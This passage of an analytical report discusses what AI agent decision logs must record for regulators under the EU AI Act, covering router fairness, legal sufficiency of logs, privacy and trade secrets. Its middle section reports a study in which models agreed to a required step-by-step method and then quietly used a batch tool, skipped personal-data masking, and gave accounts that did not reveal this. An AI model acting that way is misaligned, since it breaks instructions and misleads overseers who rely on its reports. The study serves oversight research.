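The first six entries let the regulator reconstruct the choice, and the input makes counterfactual replay possible. Solozobov points out that many logs contain enough information to repeat a decision but too little to judge whether it was appropriate.

A single record also can't show whether the router treats groups of applicants differently. Suppose the cheap model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants and the stronger one 4%, whatever their background. If the router sends 80% of career changers to the cheap model but only 50% of other applicants, the system wrongly rejects 8.8% of good career changers and 7.0% of other good applicants. Fairness tests of each model on its own would find no difference between the groups. The regulator would need records from many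 applications to find the cause.

Solozobov concludes that the existing scheme cannot fully record any of the six kinds of information for agents, because decisions and evidence are spread across several agents and companies. That conclusion comes from analysis, not tests of working systems, and recording one router's choice is a much simpler task.

### Why an intact log may not answer a legal question

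An untampered log can still be useless if it lacks the right field, as Nian and colleagues noted in *Auditable Agents*. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion for when a log can answer a yes-or-no legal question about particular events. Under this criterion, the log must classify the events in legally relevant terms and show the relationship between them that the answer depends on.

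In Janssen's main example, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a company deal, and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log shows that both did so. The legal question is whether information from the documents reached the traders, and the log can't show that unless it records that the documents were confidential and where their contents went.

In the hiring case, the log might show that the recruiter clicked "confirm" at 10:51. That entry doesn't show whether the recruiter could have intervened, which would require the authority to change the ranking and enough time to do so. Similarly, recording a model's name doesn't show that the model was still approved when it ran.

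Janssen does not claim that Article 12 requires this extra information. A plain log may satisfy the logging duty, but it would be poor evidence that the oversight Article 14 requires was possible. The argument is convincing partly because it rests on a modest claim, that nobody can recover a fact from a record that lacks the information needed to determine it. How often real logs lack that information is still unknown. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three groups of experts would answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but has not reported results.

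The criterion also doesn't cover discrimination or robustness, which depend on patterns across many cases. A record can meet the criterion and still be false or incomplete.

### Whether an agent's account matches its actions

An easier option would be to ask the agent what it did. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether such accounts can be trusted. Six models had to check 50 files one at a time, but they also had a tool that could process them all at once. In 60 sessions with the default wording, no model followed the required method. In each of its ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method and then used the tool instead.

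In a larger set of tests, compliance depended heavily on the task:

| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |
| Read files and report on each before continuing | 63% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read each file separately | 0% |

Shin suggests that training rewards answers that look helpful, and that written reasons make an answer look helpful but a careful order of work doesn't, because it is invisible. The personal data result supports this, since the models skipped steps in that task even though it offered no shortcut tool.

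The 0% figure probably overstates the problem. Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", so the instruction about method may not have been prominent. When the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time. In another test, one corrective prompt fixed all 30 sessions, and removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to about 75%. The models are also old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

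People who saw only the models' text couldn't tell when a model had followed the instructions. The majority of nine raters recognised none of the 15 sessions in which one had. Guessing should have done better, so the raters may have been too suspicious. Language models acting as judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. Automatic checks of the tool logs were at least 95% accurate.

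The software running the selector should therefore write the score, the threshold and the tool calls to the selection record. The 97% result shows that models readily write reasons when asked, but not that those reasons explain their choices. If an agent chose a skill because its description matched the task, the record should include the description and the shortlist, and label the agent's explanation as the agent's own account.

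### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storing the records costs little, since a million of them at two kilobytes each would take up two gigabytes. It costs more to build the logging, have people review the results and keep old models available for reruns. Reruns may be impossible once a supplier retires a model. Solozobov's scheme reduces the cost by keeping brief records of every decision and fuller ones for a sample. The brief record would have to include the selected model, or most complaints would concern decisions with no evidence of the selection. Driouich and colleagues treat logging only a sample of events as a compliance gap.

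Privacy is a stronger objection, because a record that allows a rerun contains the applicant's CV. The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The insurer could store the CV once, under restricted access, and put only a reference to it in the log. Deleting the CV would then protect the applicant, but the insurer could no longer do a rerun.

Checking for discrimination may require even more sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must restrict access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

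A router's threshold and selection rules may also be trade secrets, and publishing them could help people steer the router. The Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, so a regulator could see the rules without making them public. The insurer has no such general right to see them. Article 25 protects trade secrets when an earlier provider has to help a new one, but that clause does not mention agreements with component suppliers. The provider and the router company would therefore have to negotiate what to disclose. A cryptographic proof like *VeriRouter*'s would keep the rules secret from the insurer, but someone would still have to judge whether they were fair to the nurse.
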